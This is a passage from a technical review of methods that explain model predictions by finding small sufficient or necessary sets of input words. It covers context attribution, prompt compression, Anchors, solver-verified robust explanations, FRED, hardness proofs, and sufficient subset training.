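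Scoring each passage alone fails in the opposite case, when passages are informative only together. "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together show that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither does alone. The same problems occur with single words, as with "great" and "superb" and with "not" and "bad".

TracLLM combines scoring with a search. To find the K most important passages, it divides the context into 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each of those in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. Finding five passages out of 200 requires scoring at most 60 groups. In a test with planted false texts, it found 89% of them.

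The search can't recover a group it has discarded, so it may lose a passage that matters only in combination with one from another group. To reduce this risk, TracLLM averages only a group's largest contributions across different contexts, for example the top 20%, so that a passage useful in a few combinations still gets a high score.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, also run the model on subsets of the passages, using earlier results to choose the next subset. Their method needed up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods for similar or better quality. It uses the runs to estimate how relevant each passage is, so the result is again a set of scores. Neither this method nor TracLLM looks for the smallest set of passages that would produce the same answer.

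### Shortening a prompt is a different aim

Much of the recent work on removing tokens is meant to save money and time. It uses the same operations as a search for an explanation, but the shortened prompt has to produce good answers, which may differ from the answers to the full prompt. An explanation has to preserve the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* tests a model on HotpotQA, where each question depends on two passages mixed with irrelevant ones. The model answered much better when it received only the two relevant passages. If removing the irrelevant passages corrects a wrong answer, shortening the context has worked, but the passages that remain cannot explain why the model was wrong before.

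Some of these methods search using delta debugging, a technique from software testing that splits an input into parts and discards unneeded ones until no remaining part can be removed. *SkillReducer* (2026) applies it to the clauses that describe an AI agent's skills, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to prompts that contain worked examples. The standard method assumes that adding text never breaks a prompt that already works, which is not always true of language models.

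Others rank tokens. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FrugalPrompt*, take salience scores from a small BERT model, keep the highest-scoring 50%, 60% or 80% of a prompt's tokens, and send them to a much larger model. These are the accuracies for Llama 3 70B with the better scoring method for most tasks:

| Task | Full prompt | 80% of tokens | 50% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.3% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
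| Question answering | 87.4% | 86.2% | 81.6% |
| Mathematics | 91.9% | 66.9% | 23.1% |

Raiyan and colleagues offer a bound that helps explain the collapse in mathematics. If deleting any single token does harm in proportion to its score at most, and deleting two together adds at most a fixed amount γ of extra harm, then for q deleted tokens

increase in loss ≤ C × (sum of the deleted tokens' scores) + γ × q(q − 1)/2

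The last factor is the number of pairs among the deleted tokens. Deleting the lowest-scoring tokens keeps the first term as small as possible but does nothing to limit the second, because the number of pairs still grows from 4,950 for 100 deleted tokens to 19,900 for 200. The bound shows how the problem grows with the number of deleted tokens but not how large it is, because C and γ were not estimated.

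These scores would be doubtful as explanations anyway, because they come from BERT rather than the model that answers. For some tasks, the choice of tokens hardly mattered when 80% of them were kept. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered about 84–85% of the questions correctly with a random 80% of the tokens, compared with 88% with the full prompt.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, start from the goal of a subset search, which is to find the set of reasoning tokens, of a given size, that makes the right answer most probable. There are too many sets to try, so they score each token instead. Their method, MIST, estimates how much the answer's probability falls when a token's internal representation is erased from the full trace, and how much it rises when that representation alone is added to a run with no trace. Two backward passes give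 both estimates for every token.

They then fine-tuned models on the shortened traces. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 21.3% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 2.4%. With TokenSkip, which takes its scores from a separate model, it wrote 20.0% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 4.3%. On harder mathematics, Qwen2.5 1.5B wrote 9.3% fewer tokens and became 5.3% more accurate. This gain means that the shorter traces did not simply preserve what the model did before.

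One of their side results is relevant to searching. In 100 traces, the rankings by the two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of each ranking had 28% of tokens in common, about what chance would give. The rankings should be similar if tokens contributed separately, so the disagreement suggests that reasoning tokens often matter in combination, though some of it may arise because the two scores alter the model in different ways.

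Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, shorten reasoning traces one token at a time. They delete the token whose removal least reduces the probability of the answer and the remaining reasoning, rescore the other tokens, and repeat. Equations mostly survived, while pronouns and other references were deleted early. Llama 2 7B learned more from these traces than from traces cut to the same length by TokenSkip, by attention or by how predictable each token was. They do not present the surviving tokens as a faithful explanation, and they leave wider searches, such as beam search, for later work.

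Halving a 300-token trace by this method takes 33,825 evaluations, while MIST needs two backward passes. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as computationally demanding but did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how much quality is lost by using scores that take less computation.

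## Sets that hold when the other words change

Most of the searches so far test a set of words by keeping it and masking or deleting everything else. This checks only one of the many texts that contain those words. For the review "a great cast, a superb score and not a bad scene in it", the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 when it sees only "not" and "bad". But it might answer "negative" to "an awful cast, a dreadful score and not a bad scene in it", which also contains both words.

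Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency, which differ in what replaces the words outside the set. The notation (S, z) means a text that keeps the words in S and takes all the others from z. Suppose that any of ten adjectives can replace "great", that any of the same ten can replace "superb", and that the model classifies 97 of the resulting 100 reviews, which all contain "not" and "bad", as positive.

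| Kind | Condition | Is {not, bad} sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | label(S, b) = label(full text) for one fixed blank b, such as a row of mask tokens | Yes, the model gives "positive" 0.90 |
| Probabilistic | P[label(S, z) = label(full text)] ≥ 1 − δ for random z | Yes if δ is 0.05, since 97% stay positive |
| Robust | label(S, z) = label(full text) for every z in a chosen region | No, three reviews change the label |

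Adding "great" to the set would make it robust if the label then stayed the same for all ten replacements of "superb".

The value of a robust set depends on its region. If the region contained only words of praise, {not, bad} might easily count as robust. A row of mask tokens may also lie outside the region, so a robust set can fail the baseline test.

Unlike masked sets, robust sets keep their guarantee when we add words to them, because keeping an extra word only rules out some of the replacements. So if dropping each word on its own breaks the guarantee, dropping several will break it too, and one check per word is enough to prove that a robust set is subset-minimal.

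### Anchors: sets that hold with high probability

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced the best-known method for probabilistic sufficiency. An anchor is a set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same when the other words change. The method replaces those other words with random words of the same part of speech, choosing words with similar embeddings more often, so that the new sentences stay coherent. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor for the prediction "positive".

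Two quantities describe an anchor A, where z is a random variant of the original text x:

precision(A) = P[label(z) = label(x), given that z contains the words in A]

coverage(A) = P[z contains the words in A]

The aim is to find the set with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. The full text always has a precision of 1, but its coverage is low because hardly any variant contains all its words. Short sets usually have higher coverage.

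The search has to estimate each candidate set's precision by running the model on random variants, and it has to decide how many runs to give each candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate set is a machine, and each play runs the model on one variant that contains the set's words. A play wins if the label stays the same.

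To find the best candidate, the method repeatedly tests two of them, the one with the highest estimated precision and the one among the rest whose precision could plausibly be highest. It stops when the second can't be better than the first by more than a tolerance set at 0.1. This way, clearly bad candidates use few runs.

A beam search builds the sets:

1. Start with no words, and form candidates by adding one word at a time.
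2. Use the bandit method to find the ten candidates with the highest precision.
3. Accept a candidate as an anchor if the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.95.
4. Add another word to each of the ten and repeat, discarding any set with lower coverage than the best anchor so far. Adding words can only reduce coverage.
5. Return the anchor with the highest coverage.

A search that builds up from single words can miss pairs such as "not" and "bad", as the forward search did on the four-word review. The beam reduces this risk. In a text of ten words or fewer, the search keeps every word after the first round. In a longer text, it can still form the pair if it keeps either word.

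One of the paper's examples resembles the SQuAD question that input reduction cut to "did". A model that answers questions about images answered "dog" when asked which animal a picture featured, and the anchor was the single word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" These answers are better evidence that the model ignores most of the question than an answer to "What" alone would be, because the model was given complete questions, although some were odd.

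Anchors become long when a prediction is close to the boundary between two labels. For one person, a model predicted a 0.57 probability of a salary above $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of the person's twelve attributes. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's scores may be more informative in such cases.

### Predicting what the model will do

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict a model's behaviour. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In two tasks, models used tables of personal data to predict income or rearrest after prison. The other two tasks each used questions about an image. Each student saw anchors for one dataset and LIME scores for the other, and likewise for the two images.

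The students predicted the model's output for ten new people or twenty new questions, before and after seeing an explanation. They could also answer "I don't know". These are the results after one explanation, in percent:

| Task | Predictions that were right: no explanation | LIME | Anchor | Cases they answered: no explanation | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8 | 68.3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
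| Rearrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 63.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| First image | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 39.8 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second image | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 30.8 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Students also took less time with anchors, at 4 to 14 seconds per prediction compared with 9 to 29 seconds with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors.

Much of the gain came from students knowing when not to answer. Multiplying the two percentages gives a rough share of all cases that students predicted correctly. That share was higher with LIME on every task, and for income it was 61% against 43% with anchors. But students also predicted about 28% of the income cases wrongly with LIME, and none wrongly with anchors. Anchors therefore suit a user for whom a confident mistake is worse than no answer.

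The results changed somewhat when the students saw a second explanation. Their precision on the income task was then 89.9% with LIME and 87.4% with anchors, but on the rearrest task it was 72.9% with LIME and 95.8% with anchors. None of the tasks involved classifying text, so the study gives only indirect evidence about word sets.

### Why Anchors scored badly in the contest

Anchors scored poorly in the equal-budget comparison on six datasets partly because an anchor only has to preserve the label, not the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 95% confident in "positive" on the full review and 60% confident on every variant that contains the anchor. The anchor's precision is a perfect 1, but if the model is also 60% confident when the other words are hidden, its Sufficiency score is a poor 0.35. Anchors also stops adding words once it has a good rule, even if the test allows a longer explanation.

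Tests in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) show the effect of length. On film reviews classified by DistilBERT, anchors contained about 4% of the words and LIME's explanations 29%. Comprehensiveness was 0.003 for anchors and 0.019 for LIME. On restaurant reviews classified by RoBERTa, both used about 13% of the words, and anchors had a slightly better Sufficiency score (0.509 against 0.527, where lower is better).

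Length and objective can't fully explain the differences between the two methods. On film reviews classified by RoBERTa, their explanations were almost equally short, but Anchors had a Sufficiency score of 0.463 and LIME 0.348. Anchors was also less stable. When Lopardo and colleagues reran each method on the same reviews, the overlap with the original explanation averaged 0.64 for Anchors and 0.81 for LIME, where 1 means identical sets.

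### Optimal robust explanations: sets with a proof

Even if the estimate is exact, 95% precision means that one variant in twenty can change the label. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, instead look for sets that provably keep the label the same for every variant within a region.

To define the region, they find the k words whose embeddings are closest to each word in the text, often with k = 15 or 25. They then draw the smallest box that contains those embeddings. Their embeddings have five numbers per word, so a box is a permitted range for each of the five. A word in the explanation stays fixed, while every other word can move anywhere in its box. The best explanation is

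E* = the set E with the lowest total cost, such that label(E, z) = label(full text) for every z in the boxes

If every word has the same cost, E* is a smallest robust set. The user can also assign higher costs to some words so that the solver avoids them where possible.

The region needs a limit because, if the other words could become anything, the explanation would often have to include the whole text. In La Malfa and colleagues' example, "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest robust set was the entire phrase even when each embedding could move by at most 0.1. That region is defined by distance instead of neighbouring words.

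The solvers use existing programs that check neural networks. Given a candidate set, such a program either proves that no replacement in the boxes changes the label or returns a counterexample.

One solver learns from the counterexamples. A robust set must keep at least one of the words that a counterexample changed, since otherwise the same counterexample would still be possible. The solver therefore picks the cheapest set that contains a changed word from every counterexample so far, and checks that set next. On the four-word review, the search might go like this:

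| Candidate | Words changed in the counterexample | Words a robust set must therefore keep |
|---|---|---|
| none | not | "not" |
| not | superb, bad | "not", and either "superb" or "bad" |
| not, superb | bad | "not" and "bad" |
| not, bad | no counterexample exists | |

Every robust set must meet the conditions in the last column, and the solver always tests the lowest-cost set that meets them. The first set to pass is therefore a robust set with the lowest possible cost, even though the solver never tested most of the other sets.

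Counterexamples that change few words narrow the choice fastest, so La Malfa and colleagues also use random search to generate many of them. A second solver looks for the group of words with the highest total cost that can all vary at once without changing the label, and the remaining words are the explanation. Neither solver was always faster. On one tweet the first took 25 minutes and the second less than a second, while on another the first took about 3 minutes and the second about 16.

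The result is a proof that nothing in the boxes changes this model's label for this text, and that no set that scores better on the chosen objective has the same property. The proof doesn't cover replacements outside the boxes. La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, which tends to group words of similar sentiment. So the nearest neighbours of "great" may be mostly other words of praise, in which case the proof would not cover replacing it with "awful".

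The models were also tiny, with three to six fully connected or convolutional layers and at most about 20,000 parameters, while BERT-Base has about 110 million. La Malfa and colleagues explained the models' predictions on 40 texts of 10 to 100 words from each of three sentiment datasets. The models' accuracy on the test sets ranged from 69% to 89%.

The explanations exposed some of these models' mistakes. One network labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and the robust explanation showed that it had treated "not" as a negative word by itself. The method can also test whether a decision depends on words that shouldn't matter, such as names. If no robust set exists without those words, changing them alone can change the label. In "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", every robust set included "Derrida".

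La Malfa and colleagues then checked whether anchors were robust within the same kind of boxes:

| Network | Dataset | Average precision of the anchors | Anchors that were robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

They had expected better results, because the boxes are small compared with the range of words that Anchors samples. But a single failure anywhere in the boxes counts against an anchor, and some failures may occur at points between the real words' embeddings, which correspond to no word. The table shows that high precision does not prove an anchor always holds, but it does not measure how often a real sentence would break one.

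The solver can also repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it robust. The result keeps the anchor's original words and shows how many more it needed to guarantee the prediction.

### FRED: the smallest set whose removal matters

Lopardo and colleagues also vary the other words at random, but they look for words the prediction depends on instead of words that are enough for it. Their method, FRED, makes about 3,000 copies of a text and replaces each word in each copy with a probability of one half. The replacement is either a mask token or a word with the same part of speech and, if the original word has a sentiment, the opposite sentiment.

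For any set of words c, FRED then computes

drop(c) = average confidence over all copies − average confidence over copies in which every word of c was replaced

The search returns the smallest set of words whose drop is at least a chosen share of the average confidence, 15% by default. The drop for a single word is its salience score, so the same model runs produce both a set and a ranking.

In the four-word review, masking each word with a probability of one half gives an average confidence of 0.673. The average falls to 0.529 across copies without "not", a drop of 0.144, or 21%. The drops for "great", "superb" and "bad" are 0.072, 0.063 and −0.042. Only "not" passes the 15% threshold, so FRED returns {not}. The model gives "positive" 0.45 when it sees "not" alone, so this set is far from sufficient, but "not" is the right word to remove to weaken the prediction.

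Lopardo and colleagues chose 3,000 copies to give a 95% chance that, for any set of up to ten words, at least one copy lacks them all. On average, only about three copies lack all the words in a ten-word set. The estimated drop for such a set is therefore very noisy, and a search over many sets will tend to favour those whose few copies happen to show a large drop. The estimates are much more reliable for single words, because each is missing from about half the copies.

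In the paper's tests on film reviews classified by RoBERTa, FRED with masks had a Comprehensiveness of 0.249, compared with 0.219 for LIME and 0.228 for Anchors. This advantage may come from longer explanations, which contained 6.9% of the words, compared with less than 4% for LIME and Anchors. The version of FRED that used opposite words produced explanations as short as LIME's and scored 0.209. Both versions took about 48 seconds per review.

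### How far the proofs reach

Proving even one set robust is intractable in the worst case, and a search needs many such proofs. Recent methods are therefore designed to make each proof easier or to require fewer proofs.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose output ranges always contain the original network's outputs. Any set that is provably sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. This cut the average explanation time from 208 to 122 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for a traffic sign.

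These were small image networks, and the pixels outside the set could change only slightly. Even so, on any of the three image datasets, at most 25% of anchors and at most 22% of the sets from Carter and colleagues' backward search were sufficient. The backward search tests its sets against a fixed blank, so it does not select for sets that remain sufficient when the other pixels change.

*FAME* (2026) extends provable explanations to a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network on which exact methods become intractable. Its sets may be larger than necessary, but it measures how far they could be from a minimal one.

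Another approach is to choose a model that is easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses additive models, which have a separate small network for each feature. It ranks the features by how much changing each one could weaken the prediction, then finds a provably smallest set by binary search. On a table of credit data, the sets averaged 3.8 features and took 133 seconds to find. But additive models can't represent interactions such as the one between "not" and "bad", and these interactions are what make searching for word sets worthwhile.

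Existing proofs about transformers establish something more limited. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) proved how far the embedding of one word could move without changing the label, using sentiment classifiers of one to six layers and TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. Their more precise method took an average of 16 minutes per task on six-layer models trained on SST. A robust five-word explanation of a 20-word sentence would require a proof that covers changes to the other fifteen words at the same time.

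*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check claims about circuits, which are small parts of a transformer that carry out a particular task. For example, a solver can check that a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a stated range. Verifying arbitrary language models from end to end is outside the paper's stated scope. For BERT-sized classifiers and large language models, the practical way to test a set of words against many replacements is still to sample the replacements, as Anchors does, though sampling can miss a rare one that changes the answer.

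## Training a model to name its own sufficient words

Every search described so far must run the model many times for each text, and few can determine whether a smaller sufficient set exists. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues prove that no algorithm is likely to remove this difficulty in general. They propose training the classifier to output a small sufficient set along with its label, which avoids the search.

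### How hard the exact problem is

The proofs concern networks built from ReLU units, a standard component that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every removed feature takes a fixed blank value, deciding whether an input has a sufficient subset of at most k features is NP-complete. One forward pass is enough to check a proposed subset, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

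The proof for a fixed blank starts from the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (not A or not C)". This problem is NP-complete in general. If making every variable true satisfies the formula, the problem is solved. Otherwise, one builds a network that outputs 1 when the formula is satisfied or when every variable is true, and then explains why it outputs 1 on the all-true input, using "false" as the blank.

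Keeping a set of variables now means leaving them true and making the others false. A set smaller than the full input is therefore sufficient exactly when this assignment satisfies the formula, as it does for {A} here. So even deciding whether any variable can be left out is as hard as solving the formula.

The problem is even harder for robust and probabilistic sets, because checking even one set requires accounting for every possible replacement of the other words. The robust version is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, and the probabilistic version is hard for the class NP^PP. Both classes probably contain much harder problems than NP does.

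Even finding a set close to the smallest size is hard in the worst case. With n features, the full input is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty sufficient set, so returning the full input guarantees a factor of n. Bassan and colleagues state that guaranteeing a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε above zero, is NP-hard for fixed blanks and for probabilistic sets. For robust sets, they state that guaranteeing a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is intractable.

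Their proof for fixed blanks has a gap. It starts from the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, but a nearly smallest sufficient set need not correspond to a nearly largest group. We can show that the result still holds by extending the formula example with many variables that matter only to the test of whether everything is true. Some of the few original variables are then enough if the formula has a solution, but otherwise only the full input is. A method that reliably came much closer to the smallest size would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

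### Why searches still work on ordinary text

These results show that every fast method fails on some networks and inputs, if the usual beliefs about NP are correct. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and there is no reason to expect a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews to do the same. Bassan and colleagues note that the results don't directly apply to the running time of approximate methods. Where exhaustive search was possible, Parallel Local Search and the greedy search for GPT-2 came close to its results. Those tests covered only short sentences and small sets, so they don't show how close the searches come on long texts.

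The difficulty also depends on the type of model. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) studies models that add up the weights of yes-or-no features and compare the total with a threshold. It scores each feature by how strongly its value supports the decision. If the other features take random values, with yes and no equally likely, keeping the k highest-scoring features preserves the decision at least as often as keeping any other k, so ranking the features is enough to find a best set of any given size.

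Calculating the exact probability is intractable even for these models, but random sampling estimates it well enough to find a smallest set for a threshold very close to the one requested. For decision trees, the probability is easy to calculate, but finding a smallest set, or even one of nearly the smallest size, is hard.

One of their examples shows how much longer an explanation can become when it has to hold without exception. A model has 1,000 features, all with the value "yes". The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the total must reach 1,250. To guarantee the decision, an explanation must include the first feature and 250 others. But the first feature alone preserves the decision with a probability above 0.999999, because about half of the other 999 will be "yes" by chance.

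### How sufficient subset training works

In sufficient subset training, or SST, the classifier has a second output that gives each token a mark between 0 and 1. Both outputs use the same hidden layers. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model reads the full text and outputs a label and the marks.
2. The training program keeps the tokens with a mark of at least 0.5 and replaces the rest, either with mask tokens or with random words.
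3. The model reads the altered text, and the program compares its new output with the label from the first pass.

The training minimises

loss = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_size

L_pred is the usual penalty for wrong labels on full texts. L_faith penalises the model for giving low probability, on the altered text, to the label it predicted from the full text. L_size is the sum of the marks. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ, which controls how strongly training favours short sets.

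Each of the three terms rules out a useless solution. Without L_pred, the model could classify every text as positive and mark nothing, since the label would never change. Without L_faith, it could classify well and mark nothing. Without L_size, it could mark every word, because the full text is always sufficient.

In practice, when ξ was very small, the sets for images of handwritten digits settled at 50% of the pixels instead of 100%. Bassan and colleagues think that the random starting values put about half the marks above 0.5, and that this arbitrary half was already enough for the prediction, so training did little to change the marks.

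Random masks used in training may not resemble the masks that an explanation produces. SST also addresses this problem, by training on masks that the model itself outputs. This takes only one extra pass per example, whereas searching for a mask for every training example would take far too long.

Selecting words as part of the model predates SST. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained one network to select words from a text and another to predict the label from those words alone. The second network never receives the other words, although they may influence which words the first network selects. An SST model predicts from the full text, so the words it marks can be enough to produce its label without being the words it used.

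### Results on film reviews and sentence pairs

Bassan and colleagues trained BERT models on IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. They compared SST with Anchors and the backward search of Carter and colleagues. The two middle columns show how often the model gave the same label when mask tokens or random words replaced everything outside the set.

| Dataset | Method | Share of text kept | Same label, mask tokens | Same label, random words | Seconds per text |
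|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 22.4 |
| | Backward search | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 14.9 |
| | SST trained with mask tokens | 29.0% | 98.1% | 75.7% | about 0.001 |
| | SST trained with random words | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.7% | about 0.001 |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% | 94.8 |
| | Backward search | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% | 23.1 |
| | SST trained with mask tokens | 39.0% | 95.9% | 44.8% | about 0.001 |
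| | SST trained with random words | 53.7% | 93.1% | 95.4% | about 0.001 |

This approach produces explanations much faster than searching does, and Anchors failed to finish within ten minutes on 20% of the film reviews. Accuracy on full texts fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets. However, training on IMDB took 162 minutes with mask tokens, compared with 83 minutes for an ordinary model. The backward search could have explained about 320 reviews in the extra 79 minutes. Tuning takes further time, since the researchers tried five values of ξ as well as three learning rates.

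SST's sets are less impressive. On IMDB with mask tokens, the backward search preserved the label almost as often as SST and kept fewer words. SST preserved the label far more often on SNLI, but the search's rate there, 49.3%, is suspiciously low. A backward search tests a set before returning it, so nearly all its sets should pass the same test again. Perhaps the search and the final test removed words differently, or the search's threshold was too low to preserve the label. In either case, the figure is weak evidence of how well a search can do on SNLI.

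The sets from training with random words are also close to the 50% at which the digit models got stuck. The model may have learned to predict from a fairly arbitrary half of the text without learning much about which half matters. In one published example, the set includes the telling phrases "really hard" and "off the tv", but a set containing half the review would often include such phrases by chance. A set that size is also long for an explanation, at about 100 words for a 200-word review.

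The comparison is also flawed because Anchors and the backward search explained ordinary models, while SST explained models trained on altered texts. Running the backward search on the SST models would show how much of the difference comes from the new marks and how much from the new model, but the study doesn't include this test.

Results with the other kind of replacement suggest that the model matters a good deal. On IMDB, when random words filled the gaps, sets from the SST model trained with mask tokens preserved the label for only 75.7% of reviews. The backward search reached 89.0% on an ordinary model, with shorter sets. SST had made the model good at one test of sufficiency, but much of that gain did not carry over to another.

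### A ranking with one trained cut-off

SST's marks resemble salience scores, and thresholding them at 0.5 gives a top-k explanation whose length varies from text to text. But the marked words are evaluated together during training, and the network processes the whole text before marking any word, so it can give "bad" a high mark because "not" is also present.

For the four-word review, marks of 0.9 for "not", 0.8 for "bad", 0.4 for "great" and 0.3 for "superb" would select the best pair, "not" and "bad". Raising the cut-off to 0.85 would leave only "not", and the model's probability of "positive" would fall to 0.45. The training makes the marks useful at one cut-off, so a user who wants shorter explanations may need a model trained with a larger ξ.

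The training also doesn't guarantee that a given set is sufficient or that every word in it is necessary. Sufficiency can be checked with one more forward pass, with the words outside the set replaced by mask tokens. A backward search could then remove unnecessary words, starting from the marked words instead of the whole text.

A more serious worry is that the model could learn a code. For example, it could mark only "the" in positive reviews and only "a" in negative ones, and learn to classify a masked text containing "the" as positive. All three parts of the loss could then be low, but the explanation would not show why the model classified the original review as positive. Random replacement words would make this code harder to use, since they may also include "the" and "a". Bassan and colleagues report no test for such codes.

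SST also can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made, because retraining produces a different model.

### Training a language model to predict a removal

Training a separate explainer leaves the original model unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to predict how the original would respond if part of its input were missing.

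The inputs were multiple-choice questions with an added hint, such as "The answer is B". The copy had to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The researchers got the correct responses for training by running the original without the hint. They worded the hints so that removing them changed the answer about half the time.

| Original model | Its own trained copy | The other model, trained | The original, untrained |
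|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The table shows how often each explainer got both parts right. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, which helps it explain itself better than another model can. The results on this task may have a simpler explanation. The copy probably answers most questions as the original does, so it can predict what the original would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question itself. That would give it an advantage over another model even if it had no insight into how the hint affected the original.

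This method predicts the effect of removing one given passage and doesn't search for a set of words either. We could measure that effect directly by running the original model once without the passage, so the prediction would save computation only if one response covered many possible removals. Li and colleagues advise checking such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

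### Teaching a language model to search

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, trained a language model to search for sufficient sets itself. It had to explain decisions made by nine fixed rules that allow or block requests from AI agents, so the study is about searching for sufficient sets in general rather than explaining a text classifier.

Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. In one example, the rules blocked an email because it would send credentials to a public website. The tool, the destination and the presence of credentials were enough to force that decision. The user's two previous violations looked suspicious but weren't needed.

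There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check exactly whether a set of features forces the decision whatever values the other features take, and can list every subset-minimal sufficient set. The language model was given the request and the decision but not the rules. It had thirty turns to test altered requests or use the program to check whether a set was sufficient.

A simple deletion algorithm solves this task every time with ten checks. It starts with all ten features and tries dropping each in turn. Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on records of this algorithm at work. For comparison, they trained other copies on successful attempts by two larger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They then tested the results on the main rules and on three public sets of rules that the small models had not seen:

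| Explainer | Subset-minimal answers, main rules | Subset-minimal answers, other rules | Sufficient answers, other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% | 8% | 85% |
| Trained on 148 attempts by larger models | 53% | 50% | 77% |
| Trained on 148 runs of the algorithm | 69% | 40% | 98% |
| Trained on 2,000 runs of the algorithm | 92% | 48% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, not trained for the task | 81% | 100% | 100% |

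On the main rules, copies trained on 148 examples from the algorithm scored 69% to 97% across three training runs, while those trained on 148 examples from larger models scored 36% to 53%. But the copies trained on the algorithm's examples had mostly learned a fixed routine. They still made ten checks on a set of rules with only three features, and on unfamiliar rules they often left unnecessary features in their answers.

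Haiku did better on the unfamiliar rules, although the researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning. Adding a one-sentence instruction to drop unnecessary features raised Haiku's share of subset-minimal answers from 58% to 75% on a larger set of 120 requests under the main rules.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using the exact checker to reward the small model. Their first reward gave too much weight to sufficiency. The share of subset-minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%, and the average answer went from 0.5 to 2 features more than the smallest possible. Under a second reward, which gave most weight to exact minimality, the share went from 53% to 56% in one copy of the model and fell to 6% in another. The checker made no mistakes, so the extra features under the first reward came from the balance between sufficiency and size, which ξ controls in SST.
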